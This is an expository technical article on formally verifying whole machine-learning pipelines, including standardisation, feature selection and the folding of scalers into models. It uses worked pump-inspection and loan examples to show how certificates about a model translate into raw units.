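# Verifying a learned pipeline end to end, with its standardisation and preprocessing

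## What is a learned pipeline, and what does it mean to verify one?

A learned pipeline is the whole computation that turns a raw input, in its original units (metres, years, pixel intensities), into a final output such as a diagnosis or a decision. The first steps select, clean and rescale the data for a model, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees. A later step usually converts the model's numbers into something a person or a machine can act on. "Learned" means that some of the constants in the pipeline come from training data rather than from a programmer. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input in a stated set. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes its industrial use on conventional flight software and surveys attempts to extend it to programs produced by training.

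### One record, from measurement to decision

In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a water company wants to know which of its pumps to inspect. The record for one pump gives a serial number, an age of 20 years and a vibration reading of 4.5 millimetres per second. Feature selection drops the serial number, which has no bearing on wear. The scaler then rescales the other two features with stored constants. Pumps in the training data had a mean age of 12 years with a standard deviation of 4, and a mean vibration of 3 mm/s with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the age becomes (20 − 12)/4 = 2 and the vibration becomes (4.5 − 3)/1.5 = 1. These two numbers are the model input. A linear classifier computes a score of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the last step turns any score above zero into the decision "inspect".

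What the scaler did to each feature is standardisation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The other common recipe is min-max scaling, which maps the smallest training value to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

*EmbeddedML* (2025) presents a machine-learning library with exactly these two scalers. If the ages in the training data ranged from 0 to 40 years, min-max scaling would map our pump to 0.5 and a 44-year-old pump to 1.1, because the formula doesn't confine new data to the interval.

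Fitting a step means computing its constants from data, such as a scaler's means and standard deviations or a classifier's weights, and applying it means running it with those constants fixed. Programmers often do both in one call. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) explains that StandardScaler.fit_transform computes each feature's mean and standard deviation, then uses them to rescale the same data, so that every output column has a mean of zero. The zero mean is guaranteed only for the data used to compute the constants. In service, the pipeline has to apply the old constants to each new record instead of computing new ones, because a single pump has a standard deviation of zero, which the scaler can't divide by, and a new batch of pumps will rarely have the same mean as the training data.

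Real pipelines tend to have more blocks. *PIPES* (2025), a collection of data about pipelines, combines imputation (filling in missing values), encoding (turning categories into numbers), scaling, further feature preprocessing and a classifier. It allows seven choices for scaling, including no scaling, and 9,408 pipelines in total.

Rescaling helps models that learn by gradient descent, as neural networks and many simpler models do. Gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of the error with respect to that weight, multiplied by a step size common to all the weights. In a linear model the slope is proportional to the feature's value, so recording vibration in micrometres per second instead of millimetres makes its slope a thousand times larger. A step size small enough for the vibration weight then barely changes the age weight. *Predicting Lethal Outcome (Cause) And Understanding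 Key Biomarkers* (2026), a study of heart-attack patients, gives faster convergence as a reason for scaling its features. Scaling usually makes no difference to decision trees, because a node usually compares one feature with one threshold and standardisation preserves the order of the values. For example, "age over 16 years" separates the pumps exactly as "standardised age over 1" does. Rounding aside, scaling affects only the less common trees whose nodes test a combination of features.

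Once fitting is over, the pipeline is an ordinary fixed function, and one can write it as

pipeline(x) = u(f(e(x)))

where x is the raw input, e the preprocessing, f the model and u the conversion of the output. The notation follows Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, who list the normalisation of inputs and the resizing of images among their examples. For the pumps, e is the selection and the scaler, f the linear score and u the comparison with zero. People state their requirements about x, while most verifiers work on f; the lack of a checked link between the two is the embedding gap.

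### Properties

A property is a statement that every input in a given set produces an output satisfying some condition. Cordeiro and colleagues write this with a precondition P and a postcondition Q, as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". They take f to be the model, but it can also be the whole pipeline. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

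Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. A function f is robust around an input x̂ if every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε also has ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for small constants ε and δ. For a classifier, the usual requirement is that the decision stay the same. The number ε is the perturbation radius, and it must be given with its units and its measure of distance. Suppose the company's instruments may be off by up to 0.5 mm/s and its records of age by up to a year. Within that box around our pump, the lowest score is about 0.54, at 19 years and 4 mm/s. This is still above zero, so the decision is robust.

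Monotonicity requires the output to move in a fixed direction as some input grows. For example, an older pump should never get a lower score, other things equal. Our example satisfies this because the weight on age is positive. The aerospace company Collins supplied a more serious case to VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural-network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and its monotonicity properties concern shifts of 5% to 20% from a given reading. In general, monotonicity compares two runs of the same function. The first version of VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for properties, could not express this directly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extended the language to cover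 several networks and several applications of one network.

A safety rule comes from knowledge of the domain. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. One rule, as Cordeiro and colleagues give it, is that the output must not be "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. A sensible rule for the pumps would be to inspect any pump up to 40 years old that vibrates at 6 mm/s or more. The pipeline breaks this rule, because a brand-new pump at 6 mm/s has standardised values of −3 and 2 and a score of −0.5, so it gets no inspection.

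Building one property into a model also doesn't guarantee the others. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examined tree models of the sideways slide of soft ground in earthquakes. Constraints imposed during training made the models satisfy the one requirement about monotonicity in a single feature. The models still failed three others, about thresholds and combined conditions, and verification was needed to find these failures.

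### How a verifier reaches its answer

A verifier is a program that takes a function and a property and returns one of three answers: the property holds (a certificate), the property fails (normally with a counterexample), or unknown. There are two main ways to produce a certificate, and the strongest current tools combine them.

Constraint solving searches for a counterexample. For the pump rule, the constraints are that age lies between 0 and 40, that vibration is at least 6, that the model inputs and the score obey the equations above, and that the score is at most zero. If a solver finds values that satisfy all of these, as age 0 and vibration 6 do, they are a counterexample; if it shows that none exist, the rule holds. Neural networks are harder to check because most apply a function called ReLU, max(0, x), after each weighted sum, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU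 is either off or passing its input through. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Reluplex, an early solver designed for such networks, delayed splitting into cases as long as possible, but it still needed over two days for one ACAS Xu problem on a network of 300 neurons, according to Urban and Miné. By the time of their review, another tool could complete the whole ACAS Xu set in under ten minutes on a laptop.

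Bound propagation starts from the set of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. The lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) give an example with a small network whose two inputs, a and b, each lie between 0 and 1. In the first layer, p = a + b + 4 lies in [4, 6] and q = 0.5a + 0.5b + 3 lies in [3, 4]. The next layer needs p − q. Subtracting the ranges gives [0, 3], which allows for p being at its smallest while q is at its largest. But p and q rise together, so p − q always lies in [1, 2]. These overestimates accumulate, and by the output layer the ranges for the two class scores are [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so the analysis cannot determine which class wins. Keeping each neuron as a formula in a and b shrinks the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the first class wins for every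 allowed input. When even these better bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the input set or the two cases of a ReLU and bound each piece separately. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines bound propagation with this kind of splitting.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Urban gives the example of a shopper whose four items total €14.20, but who rounds each price up to a whole euro and gets €16. Rounding up is sound because if the rounded total fits the budget, so does the real one. But it is incomplete, because on a budget of €15 it raises a false alarm. Rounding up to the next half euro gives exactly €15 and shows that the shopper can afford the items, but the sum is harder. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide correctness for every program, and so, as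 Urban and Miné put it, a tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness.

Formal methods are not supposed to give up soundness, but not every tool in the competition is sound. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs, sometimes answers that a property holds because it found no violation among the outputs it reached. Its own description in Ladner and colleagues calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". Even a tool with a sound method may contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one of its benchmarks deliberately places counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. Such checks matter more as verifiers become quicker to write. The runner-up in 2026 was built in two months with an AI coding agent.

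### Proof, testing and the arithmetic of computers

Most assurance of machine learning still relies on testing. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a lifecycle in which engineers measure the trained model's error on data kept apart from the training set, with formal verification as an additional activity. A test estimates how often the model errs on inputs like those in the sample, which a proof of robustness cannot do. But a test cannot rule out a rare failure, because the sample is always a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Two 32-bit inputs alone have about 18 quintillion possible combinations. Our pump rule could easily pass a test, since few new pumps vibrate at 6 mm/s. However, a test can run the real program, including the scaler, whereas a proof covers only the function that somebody encoded for the verifier.

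That function and the program differ even in their arithmetic. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format, float32, which neural-network libraries use by default, holds about 7 decimal digits, and float64 holds about 16. The machine rounds any number that doesn't fit to a nearby one that does, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In float32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217, and adding another 1 gives the same result. If the two 1s are added together first, the total is 16,777,218. A network computes thousands of such sums, often in an order that depends on the hardware. Verifiers commonly treat the numbers as exact reals, and their certificates are then sound only for the real-arithmetic function. The difference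 between that function and the program that runs is called the implementation gap.

### Which parts of the pipeline have had attention

Urban and Miné sort verification methods by the stage of machine learning they apply to: data preparation, training, or deployment of the trained model. Nearly all the methods they found apply to trained models, mostly neural networks. The work on training was almost entirely about robustness. For data preparation they found only two lines of work, one on detecting input data that a program never uses and the other on inferring the assumptions about input that are built into its code. Neither proves anything about preprocessing and model together. Yet they judged the preparation code to be the most fragile part of the pipeline. Programmers often regard it as disposable glue code and test it poorly, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed because the final result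 still looks plausible.

Later accounts agree, though none is as broad. In 2024, Urban was still warning of "insidious silent bugs" in data preparation. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) surveys a related field, which uses cryptographic proofs to show that a computation was carried out as claimed. It counts two studies on data and preprocessing, compared with twelve on the model's predictions. *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data*, a 2026 research paper by Park, Geißler and colleagues, still describes the data stage as "largely unexplored" by formal methods. They check datasets with a constraint solver, and the method works at a realistic size. With a suitable encoding, the solver checked the balance of classes in 40,000 bank records in under 0.4 seconds. They also check that every value in a scaled column falls within its intended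 range. But these checks cover only the rows in the dataset, not later inputs such as next year's record of a 44-year-old pump.

This neglect may be partly due to how the field divides up the work. Ashmore and colleagues place preprocessing in the data management stage. Formal verification appears two stages later and is applied to the model. This division makes sense for jobs that engineers do once, such as labelling the training examples, but a scaler runs again on every record the deployed system receives.

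## Why can a proof about the model fail to cover the pipeline?

Let S be the set of raw inputs that a requirement covers and T the set of model inputs that a verifier checks, and suppose the verifier has proved that f(z) satisfies a condition Q for every z in T. If the preprocessing e maps every member of S to a member of T, then f(e(x)) satisfies Q for every x in S, because e(x) is one of the inputs that the proof already covers. This is the transfer rule:

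a proof about f on T covers S if e(S) ⊆ T

where e(S) is the set of model inputs that S produces. If some raw input lands outside T, the proof gives no information about it.

Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct one step at a time, uses the same reasoning. Each step's guarantee must imply what the next step assumes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that properties of networks, with their preconditions and postconditions, look like statements in Hoare logic.

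*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) divides the proof of a whole program into three statements. The first is that the network has some property of its own inputs and outputs. The second is that any network with that property gives a pipeline that meets the requirement in real units. The third is that any pipeline that meets the requirement keeps the surrounding program safe. Network verifiers prove the first statement. A proof about the model alone leaves out the second, which is the transfer rule in a general form that includes the output conversion u. According to Daggitt and colleagues, no existing kind of prover suits this second statement. Network verifiers cannot reason about the discrete data and arbitrary code in e and u. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides the proof, would require someone to write out by hand a property that may range over tens of thousands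 of numbers.

### A loan decision

A hypothetical bank uses income and age to decide on loans. In its training data, income had a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and age had a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 10. The model computes the score z_income + 2·z_age from the standardised values, and the bank approves the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant aged 40 with an income of $58,000 has standardised values of 0.4 for income and 0 for age, so the score is 0.4 and the bank approves the loan.

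A verifier now checks whether the applicant stays approved when each standardised feature changes by up to 0.1. In the worst case both features fall by 0.1, and the score drops to 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the verifier issues a correct certificate. But suppose the bank wants its decisions to stay the same when the recorded age is wrong by up to three years. At 37 the applicant has a standardised age of −0.3 and a score of −0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. The proof doesn't cover this case because ages in the set T range only from 39 to 41. The approval is already lost at 38, where the score is exactly zero.

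It is easy to misread 0.1 as ten per cent of each feature's value. For this applicant, that would be four years of age and $5,800 of income, but a tenth of a standard deviation is one year and $2,000.

*Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, 2025) handles the same conversion in a real credit model, a linear classifier that takes standardised features. It computes what a rejected applicant would have had to change to get the loan, and the applicant needs that answer in raw units such as pounds or years. Changing a raw feature by a changes the standardised feature by a/σ, where σ is the feature's standard deviation, and so changes the score by w·a/σ, where w is the model's weight for that feature. In the loan example, an extra year adds 2/10 = 0.2 to the score and an extra dollar adds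 1/20,000 = 0.00005.

### What a radius means in raw units

The mean cancels when one compares two records, so for each feature i

z_i − z_i′ = (x_i − x_i′)/σ_i

The shape of the certified region depends on the measure of distance. If the certificate allows each standardised feature to change by up to ε, each raw feature may change by up to ε·σ_i, so the region is a box whose sides are proportional to the standard deviations. For the applicant above, with ε = 0.1, the box runs from $56,000 to $60,000 and from 39 to 41 years.

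If the certificate uses Euclidean distance, the condition becomes

Σ ((x_i − x_i′)/σ_i)² ≤ ε²

which describes an ellipsoid that extends ε·σ_i from its centre along each feature. Sometimes people want a single radius in raw units instead, which means fitting a ball inside the ellipsoid. The largest such ball has radius ε·σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation, as Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, note for certificates of this shape. The reason is short. Standardisation divides every component of a raw change by at least σ_min, so a change no longer than ε·σ_min has a standardised length of at most ε. A longer change in the feature with the smallest standard deviation leaves the ellipsoid.

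In the loan example this gives a radius of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which treats dollars and years as the same unit. The ball covers an error of one year or one dollar, while the ellipsoid covers an error of $2,000, so the ball keeps only 1/2,000 of the certified area. For tables that mix units, a separate tolerance for each feature is much more informative than a single radius.

Standardisation affects images less, since every pixel value has the same unit and a similar spread. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certifies a classifier from its answers on copies of the input with random noise added. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it gives standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for the three colour channels, on a scale of intensities from 0 to 1. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 after standardisation would guarantee a raw ball of radius 0.5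 × 0.1994, or about 0.1. The guaranteed region stays nearly spherical because the three deviations are almost equal, but anyone who took the 0.5 for pixel intensities would overstate the radius fivefold. The paper's experiments avoid this by adding the noise first and standardising afterwards, inside the classifier, so that the radii are in the original units.

### Lipschitz constants

Some methods obtain their radius from a bound on how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, as *Scaled Supervision is an Implicit Lipschitz Regularizer* (2025) defines it, is the smallest K for which

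‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y in the set under consideration. If a decision depends on whether a single score is above zero, no change shorter than |score|/K can reverse it. With several classes, what counts is the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the lead of the highest class score over the runner-up. If each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, Eiras and colleagues prove that the prediction stays the same within margin/(2K). The 2 is there because the leader may fall while the runner-up rises.

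The scaler also has a Lipschitz constant. In Euclidean distance it is 1/σ_min, because standardisation magnifies changes most in the feature with the smallest standard deviation, σ_min. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derives the corresponding bound for batch normalisation, a network layer that rescales its inputs by values that are fixed once the network is deployed. The Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses this property to bound a network layer by layer. If the model has constant K, the pipeline's constant is therefore at most K/σ_min, ignoring the output conversion.

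*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) states that, for any first stage with Lipschitz constant L, a radius R certified after that stage gives a certified radius of R/L before it. With R = ε and L = 1/σ_min, this is again ε·σ_min, the radius of the ball inside the ellipsoid.

The product can overestimate the pipeline's true constant. The loan model has a constant of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.236 per standardised unit, so the bound for the pipeline is 0.2236 per raw unit. The true value is √(0.00005² + 0.2²), or almost exactly 0.2. The bound is about 12% too high because the model is steepest in a direction that mixes income and age, while the scaler magnifies age far more than income. The applicant's score of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.179 in standardised units, or 1.79 in raw units, but the nearest refusal is 2 raw units away, at age 38.

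A Lipschitz constant without units is thus hard to interpret, and the scale of the data also affects training. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes models trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1, the fit was poor. Raising the limit to 10 gave a much better fit, and so did rescaling the data while keeping the limit at 1.

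### Counterexamples that no raw input can produce

The transfer rule requires only that T contain e(S), so a certificate on a larger set is still valid for the pipeline. But with a larger set, the verifier may report a spurious counterexample, which is a failure at a model input that no raw input produces.

Suppose the bank's application form accepts only ages from 18 to 75, and the bank requires that every applicant with an income of $140,000 or more be approved. Such an income has a standardised value of at least 4.5, and the youngest applicant has a standardised age of −2.2, so the score is at least 4.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 and the pipeline meets the requirement. If someone instead verifies the model alone and allows standardised ages from −3 to 3, the verifier reports a failure at −3, where the score can be as low as −1.5. This is a false alarm, because a standardised age of −3 corresponds to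 a ten-year-old, whose application the form would not accept. The range also leaves out real applicants, because it ends at 70 years, so a certificate would not cover those aged 71 to 75.

Categorical features cause the same problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no answer encoded as 1 or 0. A verifier can treat the two values as separate cases, but the computation required grows drastically with the number of categories, so people usually give it the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.005 or 0.97, which matches neither answer. One-hot encoding, which uses one column per category and puts a 1 in the column that applies, adds further impossible combinations. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) built a tool that tests models with artificially altered records.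 It treats a record as invalid unless every category column holds 0 or 1 and each categorical feature has exactly one active category, and it gives less weight to attacks that rely on invalid records.

Features may also depend on each other. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) collects datasets with known relations between columns. Its credit data have 28 features and nine non-linear relations, and its botnet traffic data have 756 features and 360 linear relations. In credit scoring, the lender computes some features from what the applicant enters, so the applicant can't change them independently. A box around a model input does not account for any of these relations.

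A spurious counterexample doesn't show that the pipeline is safe, since a real one may exist elsewhere in the same set. The models that best resist impossible inputs also won't necessarily be the ones that best resist possible inputs. Simonetto and colleagues used attacks rather than proofs to measure robustness, both with and without enforcing the relations between features. Among models with standard training, robustness to the unrestricted attacks was unrelated to robustness under the real constraints.

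An input can also be possible but very unlikely. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a search over all possible images for counterexamples for networks that read handwritten digits. The counterexamples were mostly random noise, and none looked like an image from the dataset. A faulty scanner could produce such an image, so it isn't spurious, and excluding it means choosing a smaller S. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only the inputs a network will receive in operation, but admit that in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. It is easier to determine whether the preprocessing can produce a given model input, because that depends on the code and the permitted raw values.

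### Which properties survive rescaling

Monotonicity in one feature carries over from the model to the pipeline if standardisation uses a positive scale, because the order of the values is then preserved. If the score never falls as z_age rises, it never falls as age rises. If the bank stored the year of birth and computed the age from it, the order would be reversed, and a score that rises with age would fall with the year of birth. The feature must also feed only one model input. A model that receives both income and the ratio of debt to income may be monotonic in each input without the pipeline being monotonic in the applicant's income, since a raise changes both inputs.

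Most other properties have to be translated, and some can't even be stated about the model.

| Property | Does it survive rescaling? | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in one feature | Yes, if the scale is positive and the feature feeds one model input | The score rises with standardised age and with age in years |
| Perturbation radius | No: multiply by each feature's standard deviation | 0.1 becomes one year and $2,000 |
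| Lipschitz constant | No: divide by the smallest standard deviation for an upper bound | 2.236 becomes at most 0.2236 |
| Threshold on a feature | No: subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 21 years becomes −1.9 |
| Similarity between people | No: the scaler changes who counts as close | A gap of $8,000 counts for less than a gap of five years |
| Rule about a dropped feature | The model has no variable for it | A rule about bankruptcy |

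Output thresholds can also be checked in the wrong units. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the ACAS Xu rules in its original units: if an intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947.691 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. That score is the network's raw output multiplied by about 373.95, plus 7.52, so the limit on the raw output is about 3.99. Checking the raw output against 1,500 instead would allow scores of up to about 561,000, and the certificate would be correct but practically worthless. Forgetting to convert the distance would be as bad, because the scaler subtracts the mean and divides by the range. No valid encounter gives a model input above 1, so none would meet the distance condition.

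*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposes that a classifier treat similar people similarly, and describes justifying a measure of similarity as one of the most challenging parts of the approach. Standardisation supplies such a measure without any justification. If the training data has standard deviations of 10 years for age and $20,000 for income, a 40-year-old who earns $50,000 is at a standardised distance of 0.5 from a 45-year-old on the same income and 0.4 from another 40-year-old who earns $58,000. The person with the higher income therefore counts as more similar. If the standard deviation of income were $10,000 instead, the second distance would be 0.8 and the 45-year-old would be the closer match, even though none of the three people had changed.

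Dropping a feature during preprocessing can make a rule about that feature hold or fail. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) requires that two valid inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, always get the same class. If the pipeline drops sex before the model, the two inputs become identical and the rule holds for any model. But suppose the rule is that bankrupt applicants must never get a loan, and the pipeline drops the bankruptcy flag. A bankrupt applicant then gets the same decision as a solvent one with the same income and age. Any model that approves the solvent applicant breaks the rule, and analysing the model alone cannot reveal the violation.

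Even where a rule of this kind holds, selecting features can affect groups differently. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined a credit pipeline with two preprocessing steps. The rate of favourable predictions was 0.005 higher for women than for men with both steps, and 0.117 higher for men without them. Feature selection alone changed the prediction from favourable to unfavourable for 1.1% of the women and 3.6% of the men. These figures include the step's effect on training, because removing it also changes what the classifier learns from. They still describe the pipeline as a whole, and an audit of the finished classifier would not show that they came from feature selection.

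### When verifying the model is enough

Verifying only the model can be enough, because "Q(f(e(x))) holds for every x in S" and "Q(f(z)) holds for every z in e(S)" are equivalent. If T is exactly e(S), a proof about the model also covers the pipeline, and every counterexample is real. For a scaler and a box of continuous values, translating each bound takes one subtraction and one division. In an example from Daggitt and colleagues, a car's controller receives positions between −3.25 and 3.25 metres from the centre of the road. The scaler adds 4 and divides by 8, so the verifier checks the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625.

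Verifying the model alone can also be quicker. Alberti and colleagues checked ten ACAS Xu properties in their usual scaled form, then in raw units with the scaling built into the network. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the scaled properties within the time limit, but only two of those six in raw units. The verifier nnenum was nearly as fast on most of the raw versions as on the scaled ones, but crashed on three. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three raw properties that should have none. Including the preprocessing in the proof (folding, the subject of the next section) can therefore reduce the number of properties proved and expose bugs in the tools.

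The reply assumes, however, that somebody has translated the set and the output condition correctly, and that the requirement mentions only features that reach the model. It also assumes that the deployed preprocessing uses the same constants as the translation, and that rounding doesn't push any model input out of T. A network verifier checks none of these assumptions. Daggitt and colleagues observe that engineers usually write a separate specification for each tool and rely on informal judgement that the versions agree. Their compiler derives the model's property from the property stated in real units and converts any counterexample back. It also stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each network and dataset file, so retraining the network after verification invalidates the proof. Changing the scaling constants in the deployed program would not change those hashes.

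## How are standardisation, scaling and feature selection folded into the model?

Standardisation subtracts one constant from each feature and divides the result by another. The first layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by constants, sums them and adds a further constant. Applying these two steps in sequence is equivalent to a single step of the second kind, so one layer can replace both and take the raw input directly. Folding means computing that layer's weights and biases, and it leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

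### The folded first layer

Write the raw input as a vector x. A selection matrix S has one row for each feature that the pipeline keeps, with a 1 in that feature's column and 0 everywhere else, so Sx lists the kept features. Let m be the vector of their training means and D the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations. Multiplying by D⁻¹ divides each feature by its own standard deviation, so the model input is

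z = D⁻¹(Sx − m)

If the first layer has weights W and constants b, substituting this z gives

W z + b = W D⁻¹ S x + (b − W D⁻¹ m)

The right-hand side is again a linear layer, with weights W D⁻¹ S and constants b − W D⁻¹ m.

Suppose the bank's loan records contain income, a bankruptcy flag and age, in that order, and the pipeline drops the flag. Then S has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model's score was z_income + 2·z_age, so W = (1, 2) and b = 0. Dividing the weights by the standard deviations of $20,000 and 10 years gives 0.00005 and 0.2, and S puts a zero between them for the flag. The constant is −(0.00005 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 40) = −10.5. The folded model is therefore

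score = 0.00005 × income + 0 × bankruptcy + 0.2 × age − 10.5

For the applicant aged 40 with an income of $58,000, this gives 2.9 + 8 − 10.5 = 0.4, the same score as before.

The folded and unfolded versions agree on every raw input in real arithmetic, but their code rounds differently. To check the folding, we can use the fact that two linear layers on n raw features are identical if they agree on one baseline record and on n others that each change a single feature from the baseline. Four records are therefore enough for the bank. The check must compare the first layer's outputs, because later ReLUs can hide a difference.

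Folding adds no ReLUs, so a constraint solver has no extra cases to check. Some verification tools already use the same algebra inside the network. *DNNV* (2021), a verification framework, merges batch normalisation into the layer before it, partly because many verifiers don't support batch normalisation. This rescales the layer's outputs, so it multiplies the rows of that layer's weight matrix. Folding in a scaler that sits in front of the network instead divides the columns of the first layer's weight matrix.

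Folding the scaler into a convolutional layer can make the layer's values wrong near the edges of an image. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights all over the image, and often pads the edges with zeros. When the scaler comes first, a padded zero stands for an average pixel, but after folding it stands for a black one. The folded layer therefore has to pad with the mean of each colour channel.

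### Min-max scaling, principal components and the output

Min-max scaling uses the same formula, with the minima in m and the ranges in D. Suppose a second bank has training data with incomes from $10,000 to $210,000 and ages from 20 to 70. Its model multiplies both scaled features by 10, adds the results and subtracts 6. Dividing the weights by the ranges gives 10/200,000 = 0.00005 and 10/50 = 0.2, and the constant becomes −6 − 0.5 − 4 = −10.5. The two banks' models are therefore the same function of income and age, even though their scalers and their weights before folding are different.

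Principal component analysis replaces the features with weighted sums of them. The first sum varies as much as possible over the training data, and each later one varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. A pipeline often keeps only the first few. If the rows of a matrix P hold the weights of the kept components and μ holds the feature means, the model input is P(x − μ) and the folded layer is

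W P x + (b − W P μ)

Any step of the form Ax + c folds in the same way, giving weights WA and constants Wc + b. One can fold a longer chain by working back from the model to the raw input.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the application form asks for monthly income, and the pipeline multiplies it by 12 before standardising. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month has a standardised income of (60,000 − 50,000)/20,000 = 0.5. Standardising first and then multiplying by 12 would give −27.

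The order of standardisation and principal component analysis also affects what the pipeline learns. If income and age have a correlation of 0.5, the first component of the unscaled data is almost pure income, because income varies far more in dollars than age does in years. A year of age counts as much in that component as 0.00025 dollars of income. If the pipeline standardises first, the two features get equal weights in the first component. Dropping a feature just before standardisation gives the same result as dropping it just after, because each feature is standardised with its own constants.

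Output conversion can be folded into the last layer if that layer is linear. If the conversion multiplies by a factor and adds an offset, as it does for ACAS Xu, one multiplies the last layer's weights and constants by the factor and then adds the offset to the constants. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. If only the predicted class matters, the softmax can be removed, because it never changes which score is highest. PySCIPOpt-ML's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, the documentation of a package that turns trained models into constraints for the solver SCIP, describes this shortcut.

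### Trees, support vector machines and nearest neighbours

A decision tree has no weights to rescale, so standardisation is folded into its thresholds. The test "standardised value at most t" is equivalent to "raw value at most mean + t × standard deviation", so a node that splits standardised income at 0.5 might become one that splits income at $60,000. The outputs at the leaves don't change. If the pipeline computes principal components before the tree, each folded node tests a weighted sum of raw features, which the usual tree formats can't store.

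A support vector machine classifies an input by comparing it with selected training examples, its support vectors. In the linear version, the comparisons collapse into one weighted sum, which folds like the loan model. The popular radial-basis version measures the similarity between an input z and a support vector v as exp(−γ‖z − v‖²), where γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. If s is the same support vector in raw units, this becomes

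exp(−γ Σ (x_i − s_i)²/σ_i²)

The means cancel, and each feature gets its own rate, γ/σ_i². The folded model is well defined, but software that stores a single γ can't save it in its usual file format. The polynomial version has a similar problem. It raises a product of the input and each support vector to a power. Folding adds a different constant to each product, but the formula in PySCIPOpt-ML has no constant.

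Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the answer of the most similar training examples, get the same weighted distance. Without the weights, the classifier in the loan example would compare applicants by income and practically ignore age.

For support vector machines, an alternative is to translate the whole model into a graph of basic operations and put the scaler in front. The CAISAR platform of Alberti and colleagues can translate linear, polynomial and radial-basis support vector machines this way. This general approach is slower than using a specialised verifier. On ten robustness questions about a linear classifier of handwritten digits, CAISAR gave the same answers as SAVer, a verifier built for support vector machines, but took about 19 to 22 seconds per question, compared with less than 0.06 seconds for SAVer.

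### Keeping the scaler as separate equations

A constraint solver doesn't need a folded model. For each feature, one can add a variable z_i and the equation

σ_i z_i = x_i − m_i

and then state the property about x and the model about z. The equations are linear and create no new cases, and they work equally well in front of a tree or a radial-basis machine, if the solver can handle the model itself.

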